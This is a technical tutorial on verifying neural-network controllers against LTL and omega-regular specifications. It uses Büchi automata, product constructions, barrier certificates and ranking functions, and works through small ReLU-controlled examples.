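# Verifying neural-network controllers against LTL and omega-regular specifications with Büchi automata and certificates

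## Closed loops, infinite trajectories and temporal specifications

A neural-network controller is a trained network that takes the current state of a system, such as a robot or a chemical process, and returns the action to apply next. Verifying one means proving that the system behaves as required from every permitted starting point. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) describes this as one of the particularly challenging settings, because the requirements usually involve both time and arithmetic. Bollig gives the example that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it must soon fall back below it.

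A controller has no last step, so its temporal specifications concern infinite runs, which no simulation can cover in full. One family of methods uses a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite sequences, to reduce the specification to a claim about how often certain states recur. These methods then prove the claim with a certificate, a real-valued function that satisfies certain inequalities at every state.

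### The closed loop and its traces

The plant is the system under control. In discrete time it follows a rule x' = g(x, u), where x is the current state, u the action and x' the next state. A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function such as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a function π from states to actions. Substituting π(x) for u gives the closed loop x' = g(x, π(x)), or x' = f(x) for short, which takes no further input.

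*Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) describes such a system by a state set X, a set X₀ ⊆ X of initial states, and the successor map f. It assumes that X is compact (which means closed and bounded for subsets of Euclidean space) and allows a state to have several successors under f. A trajectory is an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … that starts in X₀ and follows f at every step.

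This toy example can be checked by hand. Let the plant be x' = x + u on X = [−4, 4], with initial states X₀ = [1, 2], and let the controller be a network with two ReLU neurons, u = −1.5·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(−x). Then u = −1.5x for every x, so the closed loop is x' = −x/2. Each step overshoots the target at 0 and lands half as far away on the other side. From x₀ = 2, the trajectory is 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and so on.

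Requirements usually refer to facts such as "near the target", which logicians call atomic propositions, rather than to exact coordinates. A labelling L maps each state to the set of propositions true there. Applying L along a trajectory gives its trace, the infinite sequence L(x₀), L(x₁), L(x₂), …. In the toy case, let p stand for x > 0, n for |x| ≤ 0.1 and d for the danger zone |x| ≥ 3. The trace from x₀ = 2 then begins {p}, ∅, {p}, ∅, {p}, {n}, {p, n}, {n}. Once the labelling has turned comparisons with thresholds into propositions, the rest of the specification deals only with the order of events.

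### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of a single infinite trace. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "and", "or", "implies" and a few temporal operators, which have the following meanings at a given position in the trace.

- X φ (next): φ holds at the following position.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from now until just before that one.
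- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later position. This abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ (always): φ holds now and at every later position. This abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position, and a closed loop satisfies it if all its traces do. These clauses follow Kupferman's *Automata Theory and Model Checking*. The clause for U in Murali and colleagues' paper differs in requiring φ to hold at least once before ψ does. Read literally, it would make F φ mean "φ holds at some time after now", so a request that the system answers at once would not count as answered. The difference does not affect properties about what happens infinitely often.

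Four requirements cover much of what engineers write:

| Requirement | Formula | What every trace must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬d | never contain d |
| Recurrence | GF a | contain a at infinitely many positions |
| Persistence | FG a | contain a at every position from some point on |
| Response | G(r → F s) | follow each r with an s, at the same position or later |

GF a means that at every moment, a holds now or at some later moment. FG a means that from some moment on, a always holds. In the toy case, every second state is positive, so GF p holds and FG p fails. FG n holds because the trajectory eventually stays near the target. Bollig's threshold example has the form of a response formula, with r for "at or above the threshold" and s for "below it", though plain F doesn't capture "soon" because it sets no time limit.

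The negation of the recurrence property GF a ("a infinitely often") is the persistence property FG ¬a, so a trace violates GF a exactly when a occurs only finitely often. Proving that a occurs only finitely often therefore refutes recurrence, and much of the method relies on this.

### Why liveness needs a different kind of proof

If a trace violates G ¬d, it does so at a definite moment, and the finite prefix up to that moment is enough to prove the violation. Properties of this kind are called safety properties. No finite prefix can prove that a trace violates GF a, because however long a has been absent, it may still return. The same is true of persistence and response. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies the property.

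Safety can be proved with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains X₀, contains f(x) whenever it contains x, and contains no unsafe states. A trajectory that starts in such a set never leaves it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the toy example, the interval [−2, 2] is an inductive invariant.

However, an invariant does not show that the system makes progress. If we replace the controller with one that always outputs u = 0, then x' = x. The interval [−2, 2] is still an inductive invariant, but the system stays in its initial state and never moves closer to the target.

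Proving liveness requires a well-founded argument, one built on a quantity that cannot decrease forever. A natural number is an example, because it can be lowered only finitely many times. Computer scientists have long used such quantities, called ranking functions, to prove that programs terminate. A real number, however, can decrease forever while staying above zero, as the distance |x| does in the toy case, where it runs 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The usual remedy is to require that each step lower the value by at least some fixed amount.

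The distance |x| never rises and is never negative. Whenever the state is outside the target zone, |x| exceeds 0.1, so the next step lowers it by more than 0.05. Since |x| starts at 2 or less, this can happen fewer than 40 times. The trajectory is therefore outside the target zone for fewer than 40 steps (the bound is crude, and the actual number is at most five) and stays inside afterwards, which proves FG n.

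*Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) explains that certificates for general temporal properties combine both arguments. The invariant overestimates the set of states the system can reach, and the well-founded quantity has to decrease only within this overestimate.

### Büchi automata

Automata make it unnecessary to have a separate proof rule for each form of LTL formula. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton (NBA) consists of a finite alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states, a transition relation δ and a set of accepting states. When the automaton reads traces, each letter is a set of atomic propositions. A run on the trace σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … is a sequence of states q₀, q₁, q₂, … that starts in Q₀ and in which δ permits the move from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁ on the letter σᵢ. "Nondeterministic" means that δ may permit several moves on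 the same letter, or none, so one trace can have many runs.

An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if its run ends in an accepting state, but this condition can't apply to an infinite run, which has no last state. A Büchi automaton instead counts a run as accepting if it visits some accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, illustrates this with a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and must come on infinitely many times. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace is accepting, so proving that it rejects a trace means showing that none of its runs on that trace is accepting.

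The automaton for GF a has two states, "just read a" and "did not just read a", and only "just read a" is accepting. From either state, a letter that contains a leads to "just read a" and any other letter leads to "did not just read a". Each trace has exactly one run, which visits the accepting state once for every a.

For FG a, two states suffice again. The initial state, "waiting", is not accepting and can loop on any letter. On a letter that contains a, the run may instead move to "committed", which is accepting and can only loop, again on letters that contain a. If a fails after the move, the run cannot continue. Suppose that a trace has a at the start, loses it for one step, and has it forever after. A run that commits at the start cannot continue past the gap, and the run that waits forever never visits the accepting state. A run that commits after the gap stays in the accepting state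 forever, and one such run is enough for the automaton to accept the trace. Vardi proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton, which allows only a single run on each trace, recognises this property.

A set of traces is omega-regular if some NBA accepts exactly the traces in the set. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular property, but LTL cannot express all omega-regular properties. Kupferman sets out a standard translation from LTL to NBAs that uses sets of subformulas as states. Each state S represents the claim that the rest of the trace satisfies exactly the subformulas in S. The transitions enforce local consistency. For instance, if S contains X ψ, the next state must contain ψ. If S contains φ U ψ, then either S contains ψ, or S contains φ and the next state contains φ U ψ. These checks alone would let a run postpone ψ forever, so the acceptance condition requires every pending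 "until" to be fulfilled eventually.

A formula with k subformulas has up to 2ᵏ such sets, so the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Kupferman gives a matching lower bound, so no translation avoids this blow-up in general. Vardi considers complexity exponential in the size of the specification reasonable because specifications tend to be short. The formulas GF a and FG a need only two states each.

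To verify φ, one normally translates ¬φ into an automaton and shows that the automaton accepts no trace of the system. This is better than translating φ and complementing the resulting automaton, because negating a formula adds only one symbol, while complementation adds a second exponential blow-up to that of the translation.

### From enumerating states to certificates

Model checking is the automatic and exhaustive comparison of a system with its specification. For a system with finitely many states, the algorithm builds a finite graph that pairs system states with automaton states, then looks for a reachable accepting state that lies on a cycle. Such a cycle gives an infinite run that violates the specification. If there is none, the specification holds. The search takes time linear in the size of the graph.

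This search doesn't work in a continuous state space. The graph would have uncountably many nodes, and there may be no cycle to find even when some event recurs forever. The toy trajectory, for example, makes p true infinitely often without ever returning to the same state. Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that model checking mostly handles finite or countable state spaces, with a few tailored exceptions such as timed automata. One workaround is to model-check a finite abstraction, a graph that has a proven relation to the original system, but the graph can be too large. A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

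Certificates replace the exploration of states in a finite graph with the search for a suitable function. Abate defines a certificate as a function, usually from states to real numbers, that obeys a proof rule. Any function that meets the rule's conditions proves the property. Control theorists have long used Lyapunov functions in this way to prove stability. These are energy-like quantities that decrease towards an equilibrium.

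The simplest instance for a temporal requirement is the barrier certificate, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced for safety. In Murali and colleagues' formulation, a function B from X to the real numbers is a barrier certificate for a set of unsafe states if:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
3. for every state x with B(x) ≤ 0, the successor also has B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

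Safety follows by induction along any trajectory. Condition 1 gives B(x₀) ≤ 0, and if B(xₜ) ≤ 0 at some time t, condition 3 gives B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ 0. So B is at most zero along the whole trajectory, and by condition 2 no state on it is unsafe. The set where B ≤ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant. Each condition concerns only single states, or a state and its successor, rather than whole trajectories or a time horizon. But each must hold at infinitely many points, so testing samples cannot prove it.

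In the toy case, B(x) = x² − 5 works. It is at most −1 on [1, 2] and at least 4 in the danger zone |x| ≥ 3. If x² ≤ 5, the successor −x/2 satisfies B(−x/2) = x²/4 − 5 ≤ −3.75.

Oumer and colleagues use a stricter version of condition 3, B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) for some constant λ > 0. It implies the original because λB(x) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. It also replaces an "if … then" condition with a single inequality that is linear in B once λ is fixed, which makes the search for B easier to automate.

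A barrier certificate can occasionally prove a persistence property too, since, as Murali and colleagues observe, a system that never enters a region enters it only finitely often. But this covers only the trivial case in which the system never enters the region at all. To prove FG n for the toy loop this way, one would have to declare everything outside the target zone unsafe. The initial states lie there, so conditions 1 and 2 would contradict each other and no barrier certificate could exist. FG n can still be proved in a few lines by using the fact that the distance |x| falls.

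## Running the controller and the automaton together

We used the falling distance |x| to prove FG n for one loop and one formula. To treat every LTL formula in the same way, we run the closed loop in step with a Büchi automaton, which reads the trace as the loop produces it. Checking the formula then means checking how often the combined system visits one set of states.

### The synchronous product

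Suppose a closed loop has state set X, initial states X₀, successor function f and labelling L, and an NBA has state set Q, initial states Q₀ and transition relation δ. The states of their synchronous product are the pairs (x, q) of a loop state and an automaton state. The product starts in any pair from X₀ × Q₀. From (x, q) it moves to (f(x), q′) for every q′ that δ permits from q on the letter L(x). A pair is accepting if its automaton state is accepting.

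*Neural Closure Certificates* (Nadali, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for systems whose equations are unknown, because computing a move requires only the value f(x) and the label L(x). With a neural-network controller, we evaluate the network and apply the plant's rule to get f(x), then look up L(x).

Since f(x) is a single state, all successors of (x, q) share the same loop state and differ only in their automaton state, so there are at most |Q| of them. The automaton reads the label of the state that the loop is leaving, so an accepting state that means "just read a" appears one step after the loop enters the region where a holds. This delay does not affect whether the accepting state is visited infinitely often.

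From here on, we use a simpler example than the overshooting loop. The plant is x' = x + u on X = [0, 1], and the loop may start anywhere in X. The controller is a single ReLU neuron, u = −0.5·ReLU(x). Since x is never negative, u = −0.5x and the closed loop is x' = 0.5x. The proposition a holds when x < 0.1. If x is a robot's distance from its charger, the specification GF a requires the robot to be within 0.1 of the charger infinitely often.

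The negation of GF a is FG ¬a. Its NBA is the two-state automaton for persistence from the previous section, with ¬a in place of a. We call the waiting state q0 and the accepting, committed state q1. A run can enter q1, or stay there, only on letters without a.

In the product, letters turn into conditions on x. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *Sound and Complete Witnesses for Template-based Verification of LTL Properties*, do the same for computer programs, where the propositions in a letter join the guard of a transition (the condition under which the program may take it). For the halving loop, the product with this NBA has these moves:

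| From | If x ≥ 0.1 | If x < 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (x, q0) | (x/2, q0) or (x/2, q1) | (x/2, q0) |
| (x, q1) | (x/2, q1) | no move |

The product has uncountably many states, but nobody has to build it as a graph. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) point out in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* that a certificate over the product can be a family of ordinary functions on X, one for each automaton state. Here that means two functions.

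### The negation route: finitely many accepting visits

In an infinite product run (x₀, z₀), (x₁, z₁), …, where zₜ is the automaton state at time t, the states xₜ form a trajectory because each xₜ₊₁ equals f(xₜ). The states zₜ form a run of the automaton on the trace of that trajectory, because δ permits each move from zₜ to zₜ₊₁ on L(xₜ). Conversely, pairing any trajectory with any run of the automaton on its trace gives a product run. The product run visits accepting states infinitely often exactly when the automaton run is accepting.

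Now let the automaton be an NBA for ¬φ. The following statements are equivalent:

1. The closed loop satisfies φ.
2. No trace of the loop satisfies ¬φ.
3. The NBA accepts no trace of the loop.
4. No run of the NBA on any trace of the loop is accepting.
5. No infinite run of the product visits accepting states infinitely often.

We can verify φ by proving that every product run visits accepting states only finitely many times. This condition is equivalent to the system satisfying φ, so if the system satisfies φ and the proof still fails, the cause lies in the search for a certificate.

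The NBA's nondeterminism causes no problem here, because a certificate whose inequalities hold for every successor covers all runs, as rejection requires. In their co-Büchi paper, Murali and colleagues express this using a universal co-Büchi automaton, which accepts a word if every run on it visits the accepting states only finitely often. If we apply this rule to the states and transitions of an NBA for ¬φ, we get an automaton for φ.

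A run stops if it reaches a state with no available move. Chatterjee and colleagues count such a run as rejecting, which is the outcome we want when the automaton is built from the negated specification.

From x = 1, the halving loop produces 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. Two of the product runs look like this:

| Step | x | Does a hold? | Run that moves to q1 at once | Run that stays in q0 |
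|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | q0 | q0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | no | q1 | q0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | q1 | q0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | no | q1 | q0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | yes | q1, then no move | q0 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | yes | stopped | q0 |

The first run makes four accepting visits and stops. Other runs move to q1 later, on leaving 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, and make three, two or one accepting visits respectively. After that, no run can move to q1, because a holds from step 4 onwards. The only infinite run stays in q0 forever and makes no accepting visits, so the NBA for FG ¬a rejects this trace, and the trace satisfies GF a. A loop that starts below 1 falls below 0.1 at least as soon, so four is the maximum number of accepting visits for the whole interval.

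The example also shows why the proof has to count visits to accepting states, or do something equivalent, instead of ruling them out. Before closure certificates, researchers verified LTL specifications with barrier certificates that blocked the automaton's paths to its accepting states. Murali and colleagues observe in *Closure Certificates* that this treats the NBA like an automaton on finite words and cannot verify a system that satisfies its property but still visits an accepting state. The halving loop is one such system, so this method cannot verify it.

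A stronger claim is that every run makes at most k accepting visits, for some fixed k. The co-Büchi paper tries to prove this for k = 0 and raises k after each failure. For the halving loop, k = 4 is enough. But even if every run makes finitely many accepting visits, there may be no single k that works for all runs. If the same loop ran on [0, ∞), a run from x₀ > 1 could make about log₂(10x₀) accepting visits, which is finite for each x₀ but unbounded over all of them. Murali and colleagues state that a suitable k exists whenever visits are finite, but their proof takes a maximum over all reachable states, which may not exist when there are infinitely many states. Their statement therefore needs a uniform bound as an extra assumption.

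### The direct route: infinitely many accepting visits

The alternative is to form the product with an automaton for φ itself and prove that every product run visits accepting states infinitely often. This works if the automaton is a DBA, because each trace then has exactly one run, so "some run accepts" and "every run accepts" mean the same thing. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that all executions of a program satisfy φ if and only if every run of its product with the DBA visits accepting states infinitely often.

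The two-state automaton for GF a from the previous section is a DBA. Call its accepting state, "just read a", p1 and the other state, in which it starts, p0. Both states have the same moves, so the product goes from (x, p0) and from (x, p1) to the same place, which is (x/2, p1) if x < 0.1 and (x/2, p0) if not. Starting from x = 1, its only run is

(1, p0), (0.5, p0), (0.25, p0), (0.125, p0), (0.0625, p0), (0.03125, p1), (0.015625, p1), …

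The loop comes within 0.1 at step 4, the product reaches p1 at step 5, and from then on every state is accepting. Proving GF a this way requires showing that the product cannot stay in p0 forever.

The DBA must have a move on every letter. Take the property G b and an automaton with one accepting state, which loops on letters that contain b and has no other move. If the closed-loop system violates G b, the product run stops. Inequalities that apply to every successor hold trivially where there is no successor, so even a constant function could pass as a certificate for G b. Adding a non-accepting sink state, which receives all the missing moves and loops on every letter, prevents this. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the sink as equivalent to counting a stopped run as rejecting. The sink is optional on the negation route but necessary for soundness on the direct route, unless the automaton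 already has a move on every letter.

Chatterjee and colleagues prefer the direct route in practice whenever φ has a DBA. Their alternative is an indirect route that uses certificates for the existence of a single run. They do not compare the direct route with a proof of finitely many visits on every run, so their preference is weak evidence for choosing between the two routes described here.

### Why the direct route needs determinism

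The NBA should be built for ¬φ, and the halving loop shows what goes wrong with an NBA for φ itself. The loop satisfies FG a, since x stays below 0.1 from step 4 onwards. The NBA for FG a has a non-accepting state, "waiting", and an accepting state, "committed".

One product run stays in "waiting" forever and never visits an accepting state. The claim "every product run visits accepting states infinitely often" is therefore false, even though the loop satisfies FG a. No certificate for the claim can exist, so a larger template or longer training would not help.

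On other traces, a run that commits too early causes the same problem, because it gets stuck the next time a is false, or enters the sink if we have added one. A certificate that covers every successor would require even these failed runs to accept.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that, with an NBA for φ, the certificate can cover just one successor of each state if the program is fully deterministic, including its initial state. A closed loop with a fixed starting point meets this condition. For a whole set X₀, the certificate has to work from every initial state, since a good run from one does not guarantee one from the others. In the halving loop, the automaton can safely commit as soon as x < 0.1, because the loop never leaves that region.

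The search is then the difficult part. Requiring the inequality to hold for some successor creates a disjunction, and a solver must allow for different choices in different parts of the state space, whereas requiring it for every successor only adds more inequalities. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict the choices in advance, and Streett automata use a richer acceptance condition. Both have been used for stochastic loops.

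Determinism matters more when engineers have yet to design the controller. The co-Büchi paper explains that nondeterministic and universal automata are generally unsuitable for designing one, because the right run may depend on events that have not happened yet. In verification, the controller is already fixed, and the method that negates the specification can use any nondeterministic Büchi automaton.

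### Formulas with no deterministic Büchi automaton

The direct route would be enough if every formula had a DBA, but FG a has none. This result, credited to Vardi in the previous section, has a short proof by contradiction.

Suppose that some DBA accepts exactly the traces that satisfy FG a. The trace in which a holds at every position satisfies FG a, so the DBA must reach an accepting state after reading some finite number n₁ of positions. After those n₁ positions, we insert a gap of one position where a does not hold, and let a hold at every position after it. The new trace still satisfies FG a, so the DBA reaches an accepting state again, some n₂ positions after the gap. We insert another gap there and repeat this forever.

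The resulting trace consists of n₁ positions with a, a gap, n₂ positions with a, a gap, and so on. Because the DBA is deterministic, its run on a prefix is the same whatever comes later. The run on the final trace therefore includes every accepting visit from the construction, and there are infinitely many of them, so the DBA accepts the trace. But the trace has infinitely many gaps and so violates FG a, which contradicts the assumption.

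The argument does not apply to an NBA, because each time we insert a gap, a different run that commits later can accept the new trace. In the final trace, a gap follows every point where a run could commit, so no run accepts and the NBA correctly rejects the trace.

The negation of FG a is GF ¬a, which does have a DBA: the two-state automaton for GF a with "contains a" and "does not contain a" swapped. We can therefore verify FG a by forming the product with that DBA and proving that it visits accepting states only finitely often. Every product state has a single successor, so negating the specification introduces no branching in this case.

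The four requirements from the first section differ in this respect:

| Requirement | Does it have a DBA? | Its negation | Does the negation have a DBA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, G ¬d | yes | F d | yes |
| Recurrence, GF a | yes | FG ¬a | no |
| Persistence, FG a | no | GF ¬a | yes |
| Response, G(r → F s) | yes | F(r ∧ G ¬s) | no |

The DBA for response has an accepting state "nothing pending" and a non-accepting state "request pending". It stays in the second state forever only if a request is never answered. The negation of response has no DBA, for much the same reason as FG a. If it had one, we could leave a request unanswered until the automaton reached an accepting state, then answer it, make a new request and repeat. The automaton would then accept a word in which every request is answered, which violates the negation.

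For some formulas, such as GF a ∧ FG b, neither the formula nor its negation has a DBA. On traces where a always holds, this formula reduces to FG b, and on traces where b always holds, its negation reduces to FG ¬a, and no DBA recognizes either of these. The negation route still applies with an NBA and covers every LTL formula, while the direct route with a DBA covers only some.

### What negation costs

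Negating an LTL formula adds almost no work to building its automaton. In Kupferman's translation, the states are sets of subformulas, and the automaton for φ starts in the sets that contain φ. An automaton for ¬φ can use the same states, transitions and acceptance condition, but start in the sets that do not contain φ. The translation's exponential blow-up occurs for φ too.

If the specification is given as an automaton, as in the setting of Nadali and colleagues, the negation route needs its complement, an NBA that accepts exactly the traces the given NBA rejects. We cannot build the complement by simply swapping accepting and non-accepting states, since one trace may have both accepting and non-accepting runs.

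*Reducing (to) the Ranks* (2020) traces the history of complementing Büchi automata. Büchi's 1962 construction was doubly exponential. Safra later reduced the complement of an n-state automaton to n^O(n) states by first converting the automaton to a deterministic one with a different acceptance condition. Michel proved that some n-state automata have no complement with fewer than n! states, and Yan raised this lower bound to about (0.76n)ⁿ in *Lower Bounds for Complementation of omega-Automata Via the Full Automata Technique* (2008). Schewe's construction in *Büchi complementation made tight* (2009) came within a factor of order n² of Yan's bound, which leaves little room for improvement in the worst case.

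For n = 10, n! is about 3.6 million and (0.76n)ⁿ is about 640 million. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the bound describes growth for large n and many automata have far smaller complements. Still, a larger automaton means more coefficients to find when searching for a certificate. A quadratic polynomial in six variables has 28 coefficients, so with one polynomial per automaton state, two states require 56 coefficients and a thousand states require 28,000. Closure certificates, which are defined on pairs of states, need one function for each pair of automaton states, so the number of functions grows with |Q|².

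Complementation is also easy if the given automaton is a DBA. A DBA rejects a trace exactly when its run eventually stays among the non-accepting states. The complement has two copies of the DBA. The first has all the DBA's states, none of them accepting, and the second has only the DBA's non-accepting states, all of them now accepting. A run can jump from the first copy to the second at any time, and a run in the second copy stops if the DBA would enter an accepting state. The complement has at most twice as many states as the DBA.

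Applying the construction to the DBA for GF a gives p0 and p1 in the first copy and p0 alone in the second. The two states in the first copy have identical moves, so we can merge them into q0. The p0 in the second copy becomes q1, which gives the two-state NBA for FG ¬a from the start of the example.

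## Ranking functions over product states

The negation approach requires a proof that no product run visits accepting states infinitely often. Barrier certificates cannot track the number of visits, but they can show that certain automaton transitions never occur. An earlier method builds its proof entirely from such results.

### Blocking automaton moves with barriers

An accepting run of the automaton for ¬φ has to reach an accepting state and keep returning to it, so to verify φ it is enough to rule out every path to each accepting state or every path from it back to itself. *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski, 2014) gives a procedure based on this idea for systems described by a differential equation and LTL formulas without the next operator X.

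For each accepting state, the procedure lists the automaton's paths from the initial states to that state, and the cycles from that state back to itself. Loops make the full list infinite, but Wongpiromsarn and colleagues prove that the finite list of paths and cycles without repeated edges is enough. The procedure must then break all the listed paths or all the listed cycles.

To break a path or cycle, the procedure looks for three consecutive automaton states r, s and t such that no trajectory can trigger the move from r to s and then the move from s to t. Let Y₀ be the region whose labels allow the first move and Y₁ the region whose labels allow the second. Let Y contain both regions and every system state whose label lets the automaton loop at s. The procedure searches for a barrier certificate that is at most zero on Y₀, positive on Y₁, and never increasing along a trajectory that is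 in Y but has not yet reached Y₁. If one exists, no trajectory gets from Y₀ to Y₁ without leaving Y, so no trace can drive the automaton through r, s and t.

The worked example is a nonlinear system with two state variables. The specification requires that a trajectory never enter region 3 after region 2, and that a trajectory from region 0 visit region 1 before region 2. The automaton for the negation has five states, one of them accepting, and the only cycle through the accepting state is a self-loop. A self-loop contains no three consecutive states to block, so the method had to break all three paths leading to the accepting state. Two polynomial barrier certificates, of degrees 10 and 8, were enough to break all three.

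The example works because its specification is a safety property, which a correct system can satisfy without ever entering the accepting state.

The halving loop x' = 0.5x from the previous section satisfies GF a, where a means x < 0.1, but some of its product runs visit the accepting state. The same procedure, adapted to discrete time, cannot verify it. In the two-state automaton for FG ¬a, the accepting state q1 has a self-loop, and the only path to it is the single move from q0. Neither the self-loop nor the path contains three consecutive states, so the procedure fails before it analyzes the controller. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that longer fragments would make the method less conservative but require more computation. Longer fragments would make it possible to verify the halving loop on [0, 1], where it never produces five labels in a row without a. But on [0, ∞) the loop can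 go any number of steps without a, depending on where it starts, so no fixed fragment length is enough.

### Co-Büchi ranking functions

A co-Büchi ranking function allows accepting visits but charges for each one. It assigns a real number B(s) to every product state s = (x, q), and this number works like a budget that never grows and loses at least a fixed amount η > 0 at every accepting visit. Writing s′ for any successor of s, the conditions are:

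1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every initial product state s.
2. If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(s′) ≥ 0.
3. If B(s) ≥ 0 and s is not accepting, then B(s′) ≤ B(s).
4. If B(s) ≥ 0 and s is accepting, then B(s′) ≤ B(s) − η.

Conditions 2 to 4 must hold for every successor. The sign convention is the reverse of the one for barrier certificates, since B is now nonnegative on the reachable states.

Oumer and colleagues give the definition for a vector of k functions, and the single function used here is the case k = 1. They replace condition 2 with a stricter linear condition, B(s′) ≥ λB(s) at every product state for some constant λ ≥ 0. They use a similar condition for barrier certificates.

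To see why the conditions suffice, take any product run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the closed loop with an NBA for ¬φ.

Condition 1 gives B(s₀) ≥ 0, and condition 2 gives B(sₜ₊₁) ≥ 0 whenever B(sₜ) ≥ 0, so by induction B is nonnegative along the whole run. The premises of conditions 3 and 4 therefore hold at every step, so B never increases, and it decreases by at least η on each move out of an accepting state.

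Suppose that m of the first T moves leave accepting states. Then B(s_T) ≤ B(s₀) − mη. Since B(s_T) ≥ 0, we have m ≤ B(s₀)/η. This bound does not depend on T, so an infinite run can visit accepting states at most B(s₀)/η times. A run that stops may make one more visit, because B does not have to decrease after a last state with no successor.

No product run therefore visits accepting states infinitely often, and by the equivalences in the previous section the closed loop satisfies φ.

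### The halving loop by the negation route

For the product with the NBA for FG ¬a, take B(x, q0) = 1, B(x, q1) = x and η = 0.05. The initial states are the pairs (x, q0), where B is 1, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 holds because x lies in [0, 1], which makes B nonnegative at every product state. Only the changes in B remain to be checked:

| Move | When | B before | B after | Required | Why it holds |
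|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, q0) → (x/2, q0) | any x | 1 | 1 | no increase | the values are equal |
| (x, q0) → (x/2, q1) | x ≥ 0.1 | 1 | x/2 | no increase | x/2 is at most 0.5 |
| (x, q1) → (x/2, q1) | x ≥ 0.1 | x | x/2 | fall of at least 0.05 | the fall is x/2, which is at least 0.05 |

When x < 0.1, the label a leaves the automaton no move from (x, q1), so no inequality applies there. This is essential because x/2 is then less than 0.05, and the ranking function could not decrease by the required amount.

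The general bound allows at most 1/0.05 = 20 visits that each lower B by at least 0.05, plus one that need not, for a total of 21. A tighter bound of 11 follows from the value of B when a run enters q1, which is x/2 and therefore at most 0.5. Each further move within q1 lowers B by at least 0.05, so there can be at most 10 such moves and at most 11 visits.

The true maximum, found in the previous section, is 4. On the run from x = 1 that commits at once, the first two moves within q1 decrease the ranking function by 0.25 and 0.125, well above the minimum decrease of 0.05 that the bound assumes. A function that counted the remaining visits exactly would give 4, but it would be a step function, which no polynomial of fixed degree can match. The looser certificate suffices because GF a only requires the number of visits to be finite.

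B(x, q0) = x would also work, and with B = x in both automaton states the certificate remains valid on [0, ∞). B then equals x₀ at the start of a run from x₀, so the proof doesn't need one limit on accepting visits that holds for every starting point.

### Büchi ranking functions

The direct route needs the opposite proof, that every run returns to the accepting states forever. A Büchi ranking function keeps conditions 1 and 2 and replaces the other two with a single condition on the states outside the accepting set:

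- If B(s) ≥ 0 and s is not accepting, then B(s′) ≤ B(s) − η.

B must stay nonnegative, but it may rise by any amount at an accepting state. B therefore limits how many steps can pass before the next accepting visit, and each visit can raise that limit again.

Soundness follows by contradiction. As before, conditions 1 and 2 make B nonnegative along the whole run. Suppose an infinite run visits accepting states only finitely often. Then from some time T onward every state is non-accepting, so B falls by at least η at every step. After more than B(s_T)/η steps, B would be negative, which contradicts conditions 1 and 2. The argument assumes that the run is infinite, which is why the DBA must have a move on every letter.

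For the product of the halving loop with the DBA for GF a, take B(x, p0) = x + 0.05, B(x, p1) = 0 and η = 0.05. The accepting state is p1, "just read a". B is nonnegative everywhere, so conditions 1 and 2 hold again, and four kinds of move remain:

| Move | When | B before | B after | Required | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, p0) → (x/2, p0) | x ≥ 0.1 | x + 0.05 | x/2 + 0.05 | fall of at least 0.05 | the fall is x/2, which is at least 0.05 |
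| (x, p0) → (x/2, p1) | x < 0.1 | x + 0.05 | 0 | fall of at least 0.05 | the fall is x + 0.05 |
| (x, p1) → (x/2, p0) | x ≥ 0.1 | 0 | x/2 + 0.05 | stay nonnegative | a rise is allowed |
| (x, p1) → (x/2, p1) | x < 0.1 | 0 | 0 | stay nonnegative | the value is 0 |

The extra 0.05 in p0 ensures that B decreases on the move into p1. Without it, B would stay the same when a loop that started at x = 0 moved from (0, p0) to (0, p1). B starts at 1.05 or less, so the product reaches p1 within 21 steps. The actual maximum is 5 steps, from x = 1.

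On the negation route, B has to bound the total number of accepting visits in a run, whereas on the direct route it only has to bound the number of steps until the next accepting visit.

### Why the invariant matters

B is nonnegative everywhere in both certificates for the halving loop, so the condition "if B(s) ≥ 0" excludes no states. It becomes useful if we enlarge the state space to [0, 3], keep the initial states [0, 1], and add a second neuron to the controller, so that u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.75·ReLU(x − 1). For x ≤ 1, the new neuron outputs zero and the loop still halves x. But at x = 3, u = −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, so a robot that started there would stay there forever, far from the charger.

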